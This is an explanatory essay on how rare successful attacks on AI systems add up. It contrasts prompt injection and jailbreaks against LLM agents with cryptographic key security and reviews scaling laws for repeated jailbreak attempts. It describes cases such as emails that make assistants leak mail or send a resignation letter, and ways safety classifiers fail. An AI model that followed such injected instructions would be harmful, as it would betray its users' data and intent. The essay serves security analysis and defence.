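# Expected harm from rare security failures in AI systems: whether successful attacks can become negligibly rare

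## What residual risk means and why AI systems have it

Residual risk is the risk that remains after all defences are in place. Every AI system now in use has some, because attackers keep finding inputs that make a language model (a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text) act against the wishes of the people who built it or depend on it. Anyone who deploys such a system therefore has to ask how often attacks will succeed, how much harm they will do, and whether that harm is acceptable.

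A company that wants an AI assistant to read its incoming email must decide whether the risk that remains after it adds defences is small enough, since no defence is perfect. Much of the mail comes from strangers, and some of them may write messages meant to manipulate the assistant. Public evidence about the risk is mixed. In January 2026 Simon Willison, a software developer, described an attack on an email assistant called Superhuman AI. When a user asked for a summary of recent mail, text planted in one message made the assistant send the attacker the contents of dozens of others, including financial, legal and medical correspondence. Superhuman issued a fix. In June Willison reported on a public challenge by Fernando Irarrázaval, who had dared people to extract a secret from his assistant by writing to it. About 2,000 people made 6,000 attempts, and all of them failed. Willison still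 advised against using such a system where a successful attack could do irreversible damage, because 6,000 failed attempts don't guarantee that a more sophisticated attacker would fail.

Both assistants were agents, meaning AI systems that act through tools such as a browser, an email account or a code runner. The attack on Superhuman was a prompt injection, in which the model read material containing hidden instructions and followed them against its user's interest. A jailbreak is an input with which a user gets a model to do something its safeguards are meant to prevent, such as explaining how to make an illegal drug. A company that installs an email assistant puts its own data at risk first, whereas the victims of a jailbreak may be strangers who never agreed to the risk, a problem that also came up in the 2026 dispute over Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.

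Developers use several defences at once. OpenAI's *Prompt injections* lists among them automatic monitoring, sandboxing (running the agent in a closed-off environment), rewarding outsiders who report weaknesses, and asking the user to confirm before consequential actions. Another common defence is a safety classifier, a separate model that checks requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The email company might use one to block any outgoing reply that contains a password.

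Developers look for the gaps that remain through red teaming, in which people or programs attack a system with permission. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained a model to attack the agent in its web browser, Atlas. The attacking model could try a draft attack in a simulator, receive a full record of how the agent would have reacted, and revise the draft several times before committing to it. When a user asked the agent for an out-of-office reply, one of the resulting emails caused it to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive instead.

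Such tests usually measure the attack success rate, the share of attacks that succeed. The rate depends on whether the testers count attempts or targets. Suppose, with invented figures, that testers send 100 hostile messages to each of 50 copies of the email assistant, and that ten copies fail once each. The attack success rate is then 0.2% per attempt, but 20% per target after 100 attempts. Expected harm, which neither rate measures, is the number of attempts over a stated period times the chance that each succeeds times the average harm of a success. If the company receives 10,000 hostile messages a year, each with a 0.2% chance of success, and a success costs $3,000 on average (also invented figures), its expected harm is $60,000 a year.

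### One stream of text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Before the email assistant produces anything, the software around it combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, and the text of the emails into one long sequence of tokens. The model calculates a likely next token from the whole sequence, adds it to the end, and repeats. This procedure does not limit which parts of the sequence can act as instructions. Developers insert markers that label the source of each part, and they train models to give the developer's words priority over text from outside. But the markers are also tokens, and the priority is a tendency learned from examples, which can be strong but does not guarantee that the model will ignore instructions in an email.

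Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, looked for this tendency inside the models. They placed identical passages of neutral text within different role markers and used the results to build a probe, a tool that infers from a model's internal activity which speaker the model attributes text to. When the markers and the style of a passage pointed to different speakers, the model's attribution followed the style, so injected text that sounded like a privileged speaker registered as coming from that speaker. In their summary of the work, which Willison quotes, they add that rewording a human reader would barely notice cut the average success rate of the attacks in their dataset from 61% to 10%. So the models do distinguish between speakers, but only by degree and partly from style, which the attacker controls.

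SQL injection, a weakness in ordinary software, looks much the same. Many websites keep their records in a database and query it in a language called SQL. If a program builds each query by pasting a visitor's input into the text of the command, a visitor can alter the command by typing a fragment of SQL. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder for the input, and the database fixes the command's structure before the input is inserted. The database then treats whatever the visitor typed as a value, never as an instruction.

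In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C warns security professionals against relying on the similarity between the two attacks. He gives the example of recruitment software that asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve it. A database engine can enforce a separation between instructions and data because it processes them differently, but a language model only predicts the next token. Current defences try to detect injections, mark outside text as data, or train the model to prefer the developer's instructions. David C describes all three as attempts to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not make one.

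Jailbreaks need a slightly different explanation because users are entitled to give the model instructions. As with prompt injection, though, the protection is learned behaviour. Developers use examples to train a model to refuse, but a request can be worded in endless ways that resemble none of them. David C points out that filters searching for known hostile phrases fail for the same reason.

### Statements on a complete fix

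In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", and compared it with the scams and social engineering that people face online. This admission deserves some weight because OpenAI has a browser agent to promote, so it runs against the company's commercial interest. OpenAI plans to find new attacks before outsiders do and train its agents against them, which is meant to make attacks steadily harder to carry out. It predicts that this cycle can keep reducing the risk in practice, but that forecast deserves less weight because OpenAI gave no attack success rate to support it.

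In the NCSC article, David C sees "a good chance" that no one will ever mitigate prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection, and he tells organisations to treat it as a residual risk that no product can remove. He proposes thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a component with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into acting for them. On this view, designers should assume that attackers will sometimes trick the model, and should use ordinary software, whose rules do not depend on a model's judgement, to limit what it can do. He suggests that a language model may be the wrong tool for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

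OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation whose rankings of software weaknesses many developers use as a checklist. The prompt injection entry in its 2025 list for language models, *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, says it is "unclear if there are fool-proof methods of prevention". According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026), OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, published in June 2026, attributes the problem to the models' architecture. The models take in the developer's instructions, the user's request and outside text as a single stream, with no reliable way to mark some tokens as commands. OWASP links prompt injection to six of the ten categories in its list of risks for agents.

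In a newer OWASP ranking, from August 2026, prompt injection came first for the third year running, but it would not have made the top ten if OWASP had gone by recorded incidents alone. OWASP's explanation, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026), is that teams work hard to hold injections off, so few clean cases reach a public database. That is plausible, but the low count could also mean that practitioners overrate the threat. Johann Rehberger, a security researcher whom Willison quotes, warns of the opposite mistake, in which organisations take the absence of a successful attack as proof of security and gradually drop their precautions. The email company can therefore conclude little from having read of few disasters so far.

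None of these statements proves impossibility. The engineers who used the words "unlikely", "a good chance" and "unclear" were judging the models they know, and David C limits his description to current ones. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell also leave open that a model might one day acquire a genuine sense of who is speaking. They expect an endless chase after new attacks only if that does not happen.

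### Whether stopping 99% of attacks is enough

People who accept all of this still disagree about what it means for the company's decision. Willison (2025) rejects the premise that no security fix is perfect, which he reports someone always uses, when he discusses prompt injection online, to argue that a defence that works 99% of the time is worth having. He says that parameterised queries, correctly applied, protect him completely against SQL injection, and that if he applies them wrongly, he can restore complete protection by correcting the mistake. He argues that if the world's defences against SQL injection had been only 99% effective, nothing people do with databases online would be safe. Some products claim to catch 95% of prompt injections, which Willison calls "very much a failing grade" by the standards of web security in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*.

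Sander Schulhoff, a researcher known for organising prompt-injection competitions, also holds that stopping 99% of attacks is a failure. An attacker who gets through once in a hundred tries can keep the message that worked and send it to everybody, whereas a machine part that fails once in a hundred uses fails at random, and its owner can plan for that. Cryptography shows that defenders can demand much more than 99%, since nobody guesses the key to a cryptocurrency wallet.

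The SQL comparison supports a slightly weaker conclusion than the one Willison draws. Parameterised queries give complete protection only where programmers use them, and according to David C, few of the websites that depended on SQL had dealt with the problem when attacks peaked around 2010. A decade of break-ins followed before better defaults made them rare. Websites therefore had a residual risk from SQL injection too, but it came from programmers' mistakes, which people could find and correct one at a time. A weakness in how the model itself works cannot be corrected this way.

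On the other view, every form of security leaves some residual risk, which should be measured, reduced and compared with the alternatives. OpenAI takes this line when it aims for an agent that users can trust as they would a competent, security-aware colleague, a standard that no colleague meets perfectly. Anthropic has supplied some evidence for the comparison. Its coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" that uses a separate classifier model to check each action before it runs. In a study that Willison summarised in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers worked with the agent, and partway through each session a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the routine requests for approval. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, whereas auto mode would have blocked 89% of the same actions. Auto mode's 11% failure rate is much higher than that of a parameterised query but much lower than that of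 the testers.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test auto mode against 72 prompt-injection scenarios that Anthropic had not seen. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's three newest models. Willison wrote that he would love to believe the problem was solved but wanted more independent confirmation. Later that month, Rehberger published an attack on auto mode that by his account worked 80% of the time. After a reader objected, Willison conceded that the attack was not strictly a prompt injection, because the model never followed a hidden instruction, though that distinction would have mattered little to the owner of the computer.

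The two results are compatible, and they show that the disagreement depends on how a defence is tested. A figure such as 99% usually describes the share of a fixed collection of attacks that a defence stops. The company needs to know how the defence performs against an adaptive attack, which is designed against that particular defence and revised after each failure. The case for managing the risk by its size is strong if the figure holds up against adaptive attacks, but Willison's objection still applies if the figure comes only from the fixed collection.

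The two camps disagree less about damage. The email assistant as first imagined combines the three properties that Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send information out. He recommends removing one of them, and in June 2026 he welcomed OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which restricts outgoing network requests from ChatGPT by fixed rules that no model has to interpret. Some risk remains even then. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) reports that Ariel Fogel, a contributor to OWASP, told the conference that researchers have already shown attacks that need only two of the three properties. OpenAI also cautions that under Lockdown Mode an injected instruction can still reach the model and distort its answer, so a company whose assistant can't send anything could still receive a false summary of its mail.

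## How a cryptocurrency wallet makes guessing negligible, and how wallets fail anyway

Anyone can calculate the chance that a thief guesses the key to a cryptocurrency wallet, unlike the chance that an attack on a language model succeeds. The wallet holds a private key, a secret number that its owner uses to authorise payments by signing them. A Bitcoin wallet picks this number at random from about 2²⁵⁶ possibilities, roughly 10⁷⁷. The wallet uses the private key to calculate a public key, which other people use to check the owner's signatures. It then uses the public key to calculate an address, where people send coins. Both calculations are easy, but nobody has a practical way to reverse them. An older-style address is a 160-bit fingerprint of the public key, so there are about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ possible addresses. A thief can steal the coins at one of these addresses with any private key that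 produces the same address.

Suppose, for illustration, that 50 million such addresses hold coins and a thief makes 10¹⁸ guesses a second for 100 years. A century has about 3.2 × 10⁹ seconds, so the thief makes 3.2 × 10²⁷ guesses. Each guess has a 50 million in 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ chance of matching one of the addresses, or about 3.4 × 10⁻⁴¹. The thief's chance of opening at least one of the 50 million is therefore about 10⁻¹³, or one in ten trillion. The chance of opening one particular address is about 2 × 10⁻²¹.

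A thief who can see the public key has a better method than guessing. The best known attacks that run on ordinary computers need a number of steps roughly equal to the square root of the number of possible keys, according to *The Compendium of Super-Quadratic Computational Quantum Advantages* (2026). *How Small Can a Single Shor Run Be?* (Guang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) explains where the square root comes from. An attack that uses no special property of the underlying mathematics yields information about the key only when two of the values it calculates are equal. After W steps there are about W²/2 pairs of values, and each pair can reveal at most one possible key, so 2⁴⁰ steps can pick out a key from about 2⁸⁰ candidates. Covering all 2²⁵⁶ possible keys takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, or some ten trillion years at 10¹⁸ steps a second.

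### Negligible functions and bits of security

Cryptographers give the word "negligible" an exact meaning. An attack's success probability is negligible if, for every exponent c, it falls below 1/nᶜ once the key length n is large enough. By this definition 2⁻ⁿ is negligible, but 1/n¹⁰ shrinks too slowly to qualify, even though it is only about 8 × 10⁻²⁵ at n = 256. Doubling the key to 512 bits divides 1/n¹⁰ by about a thousand and 2⁻ⁿ by 2²⁵⁶. The definition is useful because if each attempt has a negligible chance of success, and the number of attempts grows only as a polynomial in n, the chance that any of them succeeds is still negligible.

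The definition applies to a family of systems with ever longer keys, but a real wallet has one key of fixed length, so cryptographers measure a single system's security in bits. A system has k bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2ᵏ steps. A Bitcoin key whose public half is visible is 256 bits long but has only about 128 bits of security. Better attacks exist against RSA, an older type of encryption, so it needs keys almost ten times as long for a similar level of security (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026, *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*).

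Each extra bit of security doubles the attacker's work and adds almost nothing to the owner's. It requires one more bit of key against plain guessing, or two against the square-root attack. With ordinary methods of arithmetic, doubling the key length raises the attacker's work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2²⁵⁶ and makes signing about eight times slower, which a phone would still manage in a fraction of a second. Nobody has found a setting comparable to key length for a language model. More training or a stricter filter may lower the attack success rate, but developers can't calculate in advance by how much, and a stricter filter also blocks more requests from honest users.

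### What the calculation assumes

The figure of 10⁻¹³ holds only if keys are uniformly random, the attack is well defined, the thief learns nothing from a wrong guess, and no mathematical method finds a key faster than guessing. Language models do badly on all four conditions.

Wallet keys are chosen uniformly at random, so every key is equally likely and a thief has no reason to try one before another. The inputs that break a model are distributed unevenly, and attackers can begin with messages that worked on earlier models or with a style of writing that the model tends to obey. The chance of guessing the key to a funded wallet is also easy to calculate, because it is the number of funded addresses divided by the number of possible ones, and both are known. No one can count the inputs that would break a model, so the chance of finding one can't be calculated in the same way.

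Anyone can check whether a guess at a private key is right, but deciding whether an attack on a model has succeeded often takes judgement. An answer may give a criminal half of what he needs, or he may get it by combining several answers that were each harmless. For the company with the email assistant, a forwarded contract is plainly a failure, but a summary slanted by an injected instruction is harder to classify or even to notice.

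A wrong guess at a wallet key barely helps a thief, because it rules out only one possibility in 10⁷⁷. The square-root attack does build on its earlier steps, and the designers allowed for that when they chose 256-bit keys to get 128 bits of security. Cryptographers hold encryption to a similar standard, which they define with a game. The attacker may ask the system to encrypt almost anything, and must then tell which of two messages a given ciphertext contains. The encryption is secure if the attacker's advantage over a coin toss is negligible. Dasus, in *The exam every AI guardrail fails, and how to prepare for it*, applies this game to the filters around language models, and points out that every refusal gives the attacker information for almost no effort. He also compares published attack success rates with a coin toss, but 50% is the wrong baseline, because a person who knows nothing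 wins the encryption game half the time but should almost never get past a good filter. His point about refusals doesn't depend on that comparison. Someone attacking a language model can also reuse a message that worked, as Schulhoff warned, whereas a stolen key opens only one wallet.

The mathematical assumption is that nobody can work back from a public key to the private one, which would require solving the elliptic-curve discrete logarithm problem. No one has proved that this problem is hard. The evidence is that cryptographers have studied it since the 1980s and have not found a practical way to solve it. According to Babbush and colleagues, more than 1.7 million bitcoins sit behind an early type of script that displays the full public key. Anyone who found a practical shortcut could take them, but AltcoinLog's *NSA post-quantum alert hits bitcoin, with no sign its keys are broken* (2026)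 reports that nobody has publicly shown a recovered key.

Newer assumptions deserve less trust. In July 2026 researchers at Anthropic used one of the company's models to attack HAWK, a candidate for a new signature standard. Crypto Valley Journal's *NSA guidance deepens concern over quantum risk for Bitcoin* (2026) reports that in about 60 hours, and for about $100,000, they cut the expected work of breaking one version from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. No system in production was affected. A language model's refusals don't rest on a mathematical problem that people could test in this way, and developers replace their models too often for decades of failed attacks to accumulate against any one model.

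Dasus concludes that encryption aims to make attacks impossible, while an AI filter can only make them unprofitable. Making attacks unprofitable is a sensible aim against thieves who weigh costs, but it gives less protection against someone who wants to do harm and doesn't care about the expense.

### How people lose their coins

Wallets meet these conditions only if their makers and owners do everything right. In 2023, researchers investigating a series of unexplained thefts found a fault in Libbitcoin Explorer, a widely used wallet tool. They explained in Distrust's *Milk Sad Disclosure* that the tool's command for creating new keys used the Mersenne Twister, a random number generator not meant for generating secrets. In versions 3.0.0 to 3.6.0, the generator's starting value, or seed, had only 32 bits of randomness whatever settings the user chose, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2023-39910*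 (2023), an entry in a public catalogue of software flaws.

A user who asked this tool for a 256-bit key received one that had the right length and looked random, but the tool could produce only 2³² different keys of that length, about 4.3 billion. A thief who tries a million seeds a second can get through all of them in about 72 minutes. One search covers every affected wallet, because all their keys came from the same set. Thieves used the flaw in June and July 2023. INCIBE records that the tool's makers thought their documentation gave sufficient warning against using the command, and that others disagreed.

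A similar weakness probably led to a much larger theft. LuBian was a mining pool, a group that combines computing power to earn new bitcoins. In May 2020 it controlled almost 6% of the Bitcoin network's computing power. Arkham (2025), a company that analyses public records of cryptocurrency payments, reported that someone took 127,426 bitcoins from LuBian in late December 2020, more than 90% of its holdings. They were worth $3.5 billion at the time and about $14.5 billion when Arkham published its findings. By then, neither LuBian nor the thief had mentioned the theft in public. LuBian had moved its remaining coins to new wallets three days after the first withdrawal. It had also used 1,516 transactions to send tiny payments to the thief's addresses, with a message asking for the money back.

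If LuBian's keys were weak, a second thief could also have guessed them and sent these messages while posing as the owner. Arkham took the 1.4 bitcoins spent on the messages as a sign that they really came from LuBian. Arkham wrote only that LuBian seemed to have generated its keys in a way that was open to guessing, and that the thief may have exploited this. Notebookcheck's *Intelligence agents uncover unreported 2020 Bitcoin theft from Chinese mining pool LuBian* (2025) reported a definite 32-bit flaw. The Milk Sad researchers later found better evidence, which Safeheron, a vendor of wallet technology, has summarised. They had found 2,630 weak wallets in 2023, and in 2025 a tip from an anonymous researcher helped them recognise a single pattern of number generation across a much larger group, which they connected with LuBian. Guessable keys are therefore the likely explanation for the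 theft, but LuBian has not confirmed it.

People outside the case also don't know who has held the keys since. ChainCatcher reports that the stolen amount almost exactly matches the 127,271 bitcoins in a later US indictment, and that Arkham now labels the addresses holding them as the US government's. The government has not disclosed how it obtained the keys.

In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, from a wallet belonging to the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit without guessing any keys. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Bybit required several employees to approve any transfer from the wallet, each with their own key. The thieves had tampered with the web interface that the employees used to review transfers. The employees signed what looked like a routine payment, and their valid signatures gave the thieves control of the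 wallet.

Bybit required several signatures, but the employees who signed all relied on the same interface. Engineers call this a common-mode failure, in which one cause defeats several defences at once. The odds that cryptographers had calculated also didn't cover this theft, because they were the odds of finding a key, and the thieves instead misled the people who held the keys. The email company faces the same problem if its assistant asks for confirmation before sending a message but describes the message wrongly.

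### The quantum estimate

The figure of 2¹²⁸ steps also assumes an ordinary computer. A large enough quantum computer, whose qubits can be in a combination of 0 and 1, could run Shor's algorithm, a 1994 method for working back from a public key to the private key. Babbush and colleagues, most of them at Google, estimate that this would take as few as 70 million, or about 2²⁶, of the operations that make up most of the computation. Longer keys would be a poor defence, because doubling the length squares an ordinary attacker's work but multiplies a quantum attacker's by only a small factor. An attacker with such a machine would therefore have more than a negligible chance of success.

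Nobody has built a quantum computer large enough for this attack. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) puts the largest machines at roughly 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits and at most about a hundred logical qubits, which are error-corrected units made of many physical qubits. But the estimated requirement has fallen quickly. In 2022 one conservative estimate was 317 million physical qubits for an attack lasting an hour. Babbush and colleagues brought it below 500,000 in early 2026. In October, *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues, 2026) gave an estimate of about 29,600 qubits for a one-hour attack. Most of the team works for Alice & Bob, which is developing cat qubits, and their figure assumes that one of the two main kinds of error never occurs during the calculation. Even the easiest problem in the paper would need qubits that resist this error for about two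 months, far longer than anyone has measured.

In the most recent estimate, from November 2026, Guang and colleagues looked for ways to shorten the time a quantum computer must run without error. Their best design splits the attack into 102 runs, each 3.87 times smaller than one run of an earlier design, measured by qubits times operations. The earlier design needs three runs for an estimated 99.7% chance of finding the key, and the 102 runs together take 8.79 times as much work as those three. Each run of the new design still needs 1,246 logical qubits, more than ten times as many as now exist.

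Google's researchers withheld the details of their method to avoid helping thieves, but this gained little time. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026) made designs with similar resource requirements public by June. *ECDSA.Fail* (2026) describes an open contest that followed, in which more than a hundred participants, many using AI coding agents, produced over 400 accepted improvements in about eight weeks.

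How soon an owner would be in danger depends on the type of address. The older fingerprint addresses hide the public key until the owner spends. A thief then has to find the private key before the network records the payment, which happens after ten minutes on average. Babbush and colleagues calculate that a quantum computer prepared in advance would need about nine minutes. Because the waiting time varies at random, the chance that it exceeds nine minutes is e⁻⁰·⁹, or about 41%, the thief's chance of success reported in Crypto Valley Journal's *Google Quantum AI sharply lowers the barrier to attacking Bitcoin's cryptography*. The early coins with visible public keys have no such protection, so a slower machine could take them.

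A shortcut that works on ordinary computers would be worse, because thieves already have ordinary computers. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of national security systems to replace vulnerable cryptography faster, and said that AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting some systems in current use. Bitcoin fell as much as 14% the next day, according to CBS News' *Bitcoin is tanking amid rising quantum computing risks. Here's why*. The NSA did not name the affected systems. Two days earlier Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two newer standards, but Bitcoin doesn't use that mathematics. The investor Nic Carter speculated that the private reports might concern the discrete logarithm itself, according to Crypto Valley Journal. Nobody has confirmed this, and US agencies said that the advances posed no immediate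 and widespread threat.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

A wallet owner thus has a calculated risk of 10⁻¹³ and several reasons to doubt the calculation. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to combine the two. Let X be the event that the owner fears, and let A mean that the argument behind the calculated figure is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

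The calculation gives only P(X|A), the chance of the event if the argument is sound. In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is, the overall chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

For the wallet, the calculated probability is 10⁻¹³. Suppose, again for illustration, that the argument behind it has a 10⁻⁴ chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, the owner has a 10% chance of losing the coins. The first term is about 10⁻¹³ and the second is 10⁻⁵, so the total is about 10⁻⁵, a hundred million times the calculated probability. Using the 2 × 10⁻²¹ for a single address instead of 10⁻¹³ would barely change the total.

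The invented 10⁻⁴ may well be too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and not every flawed argument is retracted. They also argue that doubt about a calculated risk this close to zero should raise the estimate, because almost any other value is higher. The correction matters much less when the calculated risk is large. In their example, a risk of 10% might become 10.001%. The correction would hardly change an attack success rate of a few per cent, but it would be far larger than a claimed failure rate of one in a billion attempts for an AI system.

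According to Ord and colleagues, an argument can fail in its theory, its model of the situation, or its arithmetic. For a wallet, the theory is that keys are hard to work out, and a quantum computer or a mathematical shortcut would overturn it. The model assumes that keys are uniformly random and that a thief needs one, but the Milk Sad keys were not uniformly random and the Bybit thieves did not need a key. The arithmetic is short enough to check by hand. A longer key lowers only the first term of the formula, so an owner who moved from 256 bits to 512 would still face a risk of about 10⁻⁵.

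To reduce the second term, an owner needs another protection that doesn't depend on the same argument. A wallet that requires two signatures, with keys from two unrelated programs, would survive a fault like Milk Sad in either program. The signers would also have to check each payment on separate systems, which the employees at Bybit did not do.

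## How small success rates add up over many attempts and several layers

A thief guessing wallet keys can make 10²⁷ guesses and still have almost no chance. People who attack language models start with far better odds, and the odds improve quickly when they try again. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, and that the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the next. A single attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so N attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᴺ. The chance that at least one succeeds is

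1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* that an attacker who makes 90 attempts has about a 60% chance of at least one success if p is 1%. When N × p is much smaller than one, the chance of at least one success is almost exactly N × p. To keep that chance below 1% over a billion attempts, a developer would therefore need p to be about 10⁻¹¹. One company's email assistant is unlikely to receive a billion hostile messages, but 100,000 companies receiving 10,000 each per year (both figures are hypothetical) would together receive a billion in a year.

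If the success rate per attempt falls to a tenth, an attacker needs about ten times as many attempts for the same chance of success, and attempts can be cheap. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues spent $9 on a run of up to 100 automated attempts per request against OpenAI's GPT-4o and got harmful answers to half of their requests.

Nguyen and colleagues warn that the formula may not describe adaptive attacks. An attacker who learns from each refusal succeeds more often than the formula predicts, while one who keeps sending a message the model always refuses succeeds less often.

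Repeated attempts also compound measurement errors. If the program that judges the answers wrongly marks 1% of harmless answers as successes, after 100 attempts it will report a success on 63% of the requests that the model never answered. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 undisguised forbidden requests 100 times each to Llama 2, a small model from 2023. A judge that only checked for refusal phrases counted a success on all 50 requests, while a stricter judge counted a success on 25.

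### Why the average rate is not enough

A published attack success rate is usually an average over many targets, such as different forbidden requests or different tasks for an agent. Two email assistants, each installed on many mailboxes, could both have an average attack success rate of 1% per attempt. With the first, every attempt on every mailbox has a 1% chance of success, so about 63% of mailboxes are compromised after 100 attempts on each. With the second, attacks always succeed on 1% of mailboxes, perhaps because of an unusual setting, and never on the rest, so 1% are compromised after one attempt on each and still 1% after 100.

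A test that makes one attempt per mailbox can't distinguish the two assistants. The difference matters a great deal to an attacker who keeps trying the same mailbox, and to the mailbox's owner. It wouldn't matter to an attacker who sends a single message to each of a million mailboxes, since about 10,000 would be compromised with either assistant.

Real targets lie somewhere between these extremes, with p varying from one to the next. Let f(p) be the density that describes how p is spread over the targets. The share still unbroken after N attempts is the average of (1 − p)ᴺ over all of them:

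share unbroken = ∫ (1 − p)ᴺ f(p) dp, taken from 0 to 1.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that f is a Beta distribution, a flexible curve whose density is proportional to p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1). A small α puts many targets close to p = 0. Multiplying this density by (1 − p)ᴺ only changes β to β + N, so the integral has an exact solution. For large N it becomes

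share unbroken ≈ C × N^(−α),

where C depends on α and β but not on N. The share unbroken therefore falls as a power of the number of attempts, which is much slower than the exponential fall for a single target. After N attempts, most of the targets still standing have a p below about 1/N, and under a Beta distribution the share of targets that resistant is proportional to N^(−α).

The table shows the share of mailboxes that have fallen in four invented cases, all with an average of 1% per attempt.

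| How p varies between mailboxes | After 1 attempt | After 100 attempts | After 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| p is 1% for every mailbox | 1% | 63% | practically 100% |
| Beta distribution, α = 1, β = 99 | 1% | 50% | 99% |
| Beta distribution, α = 0.1, β = 9.9 | 1% | 22% | 50% |
| 1% always fall, the rest never | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, proved more generally that, under mild conditions, the average follows a power law with exponent b exactly when the density of p near zero behaves like p^(b−1). The rest of the distribution affects only the early part of the curve. They also confirmed on data from jailbreak tests that each individual request became exponentially less likely to remain unbroken with more attempts. The average falls slowly because a few very resistant requests remain after the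 others have been broken.

Testing is least informative for these resistant targets. A hundred attempts on a target whose p is one in 10,000 will almost certainly produce no successes, the same result as for a target that can't fail. Schaeffer and colleagues get round this partly by counting the targets with no successes and fitting a curve that predicts the same number.

Feng and colleagues use the power law to forecast the share of targets still unbroken after N attempts, multiplying the share unbroken after n attempts by (n/N)^α. Suppose 40% of targets are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.3. The forecast is then 20% after 1,000 attempts and 10% after 10,000. If every target were equally weak, only about 0.01% would remain unbroken after 1,000 attempts. In their experiments, they used 100 attempts per request to predict the attack success rate after 1,000, with an average error of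 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 points for a simpler method.

They also found that comparisons based on one attempt can mislead. In tests on GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that did worse than another on the first attempt had overtaken it by the fifteenth. The same could happen when comparing two defences, since the one with the lower attack success rate on a single attempt may have more targets that fail after repeated attempts.

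### The dispute over the measured curves

Researchers measured the power law before anyone explained it. Hughes and colleagues tried each of 159 forbidden requests up to 10,000 times on models current in 2024. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the attack success rate, meaning the share of requests broken, was 41% after 100 attempts per request and 78% after 10,000. When they plotted −log(attack success rate) against the number of attempts on logarithmic axes, the points for many models lay close to a straight line, which indicates a power law. Once most requests have been broken, −log(attack success rate) is almost equal to the share unbroken, so this is the same law that Feng and colleagues later derived.

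Hughes and colleagues tested the law by fitting it to the first 1,000 attempts and forecasting the rest. The forecasts missed the final attack success rate by 4.6 percentage points on average. They were consistently too low for the models that ended with the highest rates, and the curve for one small model, Llama 3 8B, fell faster than any power law. Schaeffer and colleagues explained that every request to Llama 3 8B had succeeded within the permitted attempts, so no very resistant requests were left to slow the curve's fall.

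In March 2026 Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, proposed that the curve can change its form. In their formula the share unbroken after N attempts is roughly

c × N^(−ν) × e^(−μN).

The value of μ is zero if some cases come arbitrarily close to perfect safety, which leaves only the power law. If even the safest case keeps some definite chance of failure, μ is positive and the exponential factor eventually dominates. Halder and colleagues reported this crossover in open models under strong attacks, while a more capable OpenAI model stayed close to a power law. They explain the crossover by saying that a strong enough attack leaves no case nearly safe, so repeated attempts succeed much faster.

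In *Escaping Alignment* (September 2026), Biroli disputes both the fixed power law and this reading of the crossover. He made 10,000 attempts on each of 400 forbidden requests against two small open models. The exponent rose from about 0.1 after two attempts to more than 2 after several hundred, whereas a true power law requires it to stay constant. Biroli's own formula has five adjustable numbers and a gradually rising exponent. When he fitted it to the first 100 attempts on each request, it predicted the later results better than the Beta distribution did.

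Biroli attributes the crossover to the size of the test collection. Each request has its own p, so the share unbroken is an average of 400 exponential curves. After enough attempts only the hardest request contributes, and the curve for a single request is always exponential. When he repeated the calculation on random subsets of the requests, the curve turned exponential earlier for smaller subsets, which fits his explanation. If the crossover came from the model alone, adding requests should not have delayed it.

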